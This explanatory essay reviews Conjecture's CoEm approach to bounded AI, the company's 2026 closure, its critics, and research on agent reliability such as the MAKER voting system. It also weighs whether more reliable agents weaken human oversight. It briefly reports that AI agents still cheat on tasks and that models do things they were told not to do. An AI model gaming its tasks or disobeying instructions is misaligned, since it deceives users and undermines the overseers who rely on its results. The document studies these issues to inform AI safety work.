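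*The Compendium* does not mention CoEm, which gives some support to the idea that policy replaced it. The former intern also lends some support, having come to think while writing up the strategy that technical work mattered much less than they had believed. A post Leahy wrote after the roadmap is weaker evidence than it seems. It argued against the suggestion that people should simply build "safe" superintelligence, such as a godlike system that happens to love humanity, but CoEm was never a design for superintelligence.

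The dates also suggest that Conjecture did not simply swap CoEm for policy. ControlAI started in the same year as CoEm, and Conjecture published its five-phase software plan a month after *The Compendium*. More probably, its leaders came to see political success as a precondition for CoEm during 2023, and people then moved from technical work to policy because that precondition had not been met. While the AI race continued, progress on CoEm would be useful only if somebody else won the political argument, and Leahy was unusually good at arguing politics.

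A ban on superintelligence might leave little room for CoEm. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A finished CoEm could stand in for human workers, so it would probably be illegal. A more limited one might be allowed, but its makers would have to show that nobody could easily turn it into something stronger.

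## Why did Conjecture close, and does that count against the idea?

In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on his blog Expedition to the Far Lands, that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. It is less clear what happened to the rest of the staff, or whether Alfour or anyone else continued developing Tactics and CTAC.

Leahy still cared about control, the problem CoEm was meant to solve. In September 2026, six months into his new job, he said that AI models were "doing things they were told not to do" and asked whether some of those things were crimes.

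### Possible reasons for the closure

The company's record before the announcement supports several explanations. They are inferences from that record, and Leahy's own reasons may have been different.

Conjecture was short of money for its most ambitious research and could not afford to train an Empty Language Model. Its early backers, some of whom it lists on its website, included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Conjecture had at least 22 employees in 2023 by an outside count, and 20 in February 2024 according to Leahy, so it does not seem to have grown in the year it committed to CoEm.

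One reader of the 2023 proposal guessed that Conjecture had a few million dollars, and thought that building a brain-like AI within two or three years would take hundreds of millions or even billions, and hundreds or thousands of people. That estimate is probably too high for CoEm, which did not need the neuroscience-based models the reader had in mind. But even a tenth of it would have strained a company of 20 people.

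Lack of money explains why the expensive research stalled better than it explains why Conjecture closed altogether. Tactics cost little to build compared with a language model, and the company could have kept selling it with enough paying customers. Demand was probably weak. Leahy had called CoEm "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and said Conjecture was looking for a few more enterprise partners. Eighteen months later it was still looking, and its product page listed no customers. Confidentiality could account for some of this, but companies with happy customers can usually find a few who agree to be named.

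Competition from general-purpose models may be part of the reason Conjecture closed. Leahy pitched CoEms as systems that would be more reliable than GPT-4. That was a real advantage in early 2024, but OpenAI and its rivals were spending enormous sums to replace GPT-4. Conjecture never planned to match them on raw ability. It wrote in its 2023 introduction to CoEm that such systems would be less powerful than superintelligence "and this is the point". A customer who wanted invoices processed would have compared a CoEm with whatever the large companies were selling at the time.

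The last explanation is that Leahy came to think policy was more urgent. His move to ControlAI and his work on *The Compendium* fit this well. But a founder whose company is failing also needs something else to do, so the move does not show whether Leahy's change of priorities or the company's decline came first. A change of priorities would also better explain Leahy's departure than the end of the whole project, since Alfour could in principle have continued it without him.

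Conjecture probably closed for a combination of these reasons: it had too few customers to pay for its research, it could not raise enough money to do without them, and its chief executive could go somewhere he expected to do more good. If so, the closure is only weak evidence against CoEm as a technical idea. A company of 20 people with an unusual product, competing with the best-funded laboratories in the world, would quite likely have closed even if the idea was sound. A published, failed attempt to bound a system would be much stronger evidence, but Conjecture published no attempt, successful or not.

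### What critics expected in 2023

Several readers of the February 2023 proposal had predicted trouble. One said the announcement massively reduced their expectations of Conjecture. This reader argued that a small organization helps a field by producing work that others can use in their own, as Conjecture had done with its research on interpretability and simulators. They thought CoEm was disconnected from everything else in AI safety and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another asked what the company would provide that other safety researchers could use, such as papers, code or models.

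The objection that has held up best is that Conjecture left behind no CoEm component with published results that another group could pick up. It left only a roadmap, some tutorials and a description of a programming language. Secrecy made the problem worse. If the company had released even one well-tested component, the field would have lost much less when it closed.

The same critic thought Conjecture had started too late and should have begun seven years earlier to build a competitive AGI from scratch. Someone replied that the first human genome took about ten years to sequence, and that a competitor who joined after nearly seven, with a different technology, finished at about the same time. The comparison is encouraging only if the newer method is faster, as the genome competitor's was, but Conjecture itself called CoEm a "slower path" to AGI in its proposal.

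A related objection came from the history of AI. Before deep learning, researchers spent decades trying to assemble intelligence from parts they understood, with poor results. They made rapid progress after switching to large networks trained from start to finish on data, an approach Conjecture called Magic. One reader concluded that a CoEm would be harder to build than an ordinary AGI, and thought that an AI able to help with alignment research would be only slightly less advanced than a dangerous one. The reader therefore expected that some other system would probably reach the helpful stage first, and that the dangerous stage would arrive before CoEm caught up.

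The best reply came from a reader who argued that, because nobody knew how to solve alignment, a proposal that is "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches" deserved some effort. Researchers tend to neglect projects that will probably achieve nothing but could achieve a lot, so one more of those may be worth more than one more low-risk project. This is a good argument for funding CoEm in 2023, and the closure does not refute it, since most such projects fail. But it gives little support for running the project as a company that needs revenue, because customers do not pay for a small chance of a breakthrough.

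A year later, Leahy gave a different reply, saying that businesses wanted reliability anyway. It was less obvious that they would need CoEm to get it.

### What general-purpose agents can do now

AI agents are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. As of December 2026, the best general-purpose agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone first breaking those tasks into certified building blocks.

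Their progress is less surprising than it looks, because errors compound. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can work about ten times as long before it fails. Laboratories that simply kept improving their models were therefore also reducing the weakness that Conjecture wanted to sell a solution to.

They have not removed it completely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' success falls geometrically with the number of steps. Larger models were more reliable at each step, but on any nontrivial task they leveled off well short of perfection. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also reports that performance drops sharply as tasks get longer, and stresses that how agents fail depends on the field.

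*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 attempts at tasks, shows that buyers can learn little from short tests about how a model will perform on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did almost equally well on short tasks, succeeding 74.7% and 75.8% of the time, but on very long tasks Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%. The study recommends splitting a long task into shorter ones and restarting the agent at each boundary, and ranks this above every other way of improving reliability. This is close to Conjecture's method. But adding ordinary code around a model does not always help. Another kind of scaffolding, which gave agents a memory of earlier episodes, never improved their performance on long tasks and hurt six of the ten models.

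Agents also still cheat on tasks, some models far more often than others, and customers can't find out which ones do until someone has tested the finished model. Conjecture made much the same complaint about GPT-3 in 2023.

The commercial case for CoEm has weakened because buyers can get long tasks done without it. But they still cannot predict how an agent will behave during those tasks, so the safety case has lost little.

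### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for Conjecture's general approach comes from researchers with no evident connection to the company. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

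MAKER uses a separate language model call, or microagent, for each move. Each microagent receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It outputs the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next microagent, so none of them has to keep track of a long history.

The program also asks for each move several times. It accepts an answer only when that answer is ahead of every other by k votes. With k = 3, three identical answers in a row settle the matter, and if one of the first three differs, the program keeps asking until some answer leads by three. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. Then the right answer wins with probability

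1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a single mistake:

| Required lead k | Each vote 99% reliable | Each vote 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

One or two extra votes turn certain failure into near-certain success. The vote lead the program needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But this only works if the steps are small. If each microagent had to produce a long series of moves, two samples would seldom match exactly, and the computation required would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

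Retrying a step usually requires some way to recognize a bad answer, but voting works without one as long as the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. To reduce that risk, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or does not follow the required format. A rambling response is usually a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once responses passed roughly 700 tokens. When the researchers tried repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

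They ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, and k = 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

This is better evidence for Leahy's February 2024 claim, that a CoEm could repeat simple steps without error, than anything Conjecture published. Meyerson and colleagues came very close to doing so with an ordinary model and no finetuning. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why such designs work, in which cross-checking keeps errors from building up as a chain of steps gets longer. The account applies to MAKER only by analogy, and it does not cover open debate between agents, where an agent can be persuasive but wrong.

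The puzzle is also about the most favorable case possible. A few lines of ordinary code solve it perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they supplied both the plan and the division into steps. How to find a good division automatically remains an open question. Conjecture faced the same question about human thought and, in its roadmap, put off answering it.

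The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is also convenient because its current position contains everything the next move depends on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that restricting the context an agent sees makes its performance decay faster, which seems to contradict MAKER's success. The results probably differ because most work is not like the puzzle. A programmer halfway through a project relies on earlier decisions that nobody wrote down. A microagent without that information would make a well-formatted mistake, and all its copies might make the same one.

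MAKER also differs from CoEm in that it doesn't try to emulate human thinking. Its designers advise against giving agents human-level roles and prefer tiny roles that suit a machine. Conjecture wanted libraries of human-level tasks because people's long experience of human abilities was supposed to help them set limits on what the system could do. MAKER is therefore evidence for splitting tasks up and checking the pieces, but it provides little evidence about whether the pieces should resemble human thinking.

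### Reliability is not a bound

Reliability is about the inputs a system is meant to handle, so engineers can estimate it by sampling those inputs. Meyerson and colleagues did this with 10,000 random steps before they paid for the full run. A bound must hold for every input and every use of the system, including uses its makers did not think of. If a model moves a disk correctly a million times, that is no evidence about whether it could help write a computer virus.

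Ordinary code bounds what MAKER can do, because it reads only a move and a position from each response. The system as built can therefore only produce a list of disk moves, whatever information about viruses gpt-4.1-mini may contain, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code before running it. This is a small example of what Conjecture hoped for, a capable model confined to a narrow role.

As a component's work becomes more useful, its output has to be less restricted. A component that writes software or proposes experiments must be able to return almost any kind of text, and then you can't learn much about what the text will do by checking its format. One reader similarly argued in 2023 that an AI does not become understandable or robust merely because it has many components. Somebody has to demonstrate those properties for the particular design.

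Better reliability can even remove a safeguard, since a model that fails after a few hundred steps will also fail at a harmful project that takes several thousand. Voting and decomposition take that safeguard away, and Meyerson and colleagues present them as a route to AI that handles problems on the scale of organizations and societies. Conjecture's 2023 design rules excluded "autonomous agents or swarms" and kept a person in the loop. A person could inspect any one of MAKER's million steps but not all of them, and every step of a harmful plan may look ordinary.
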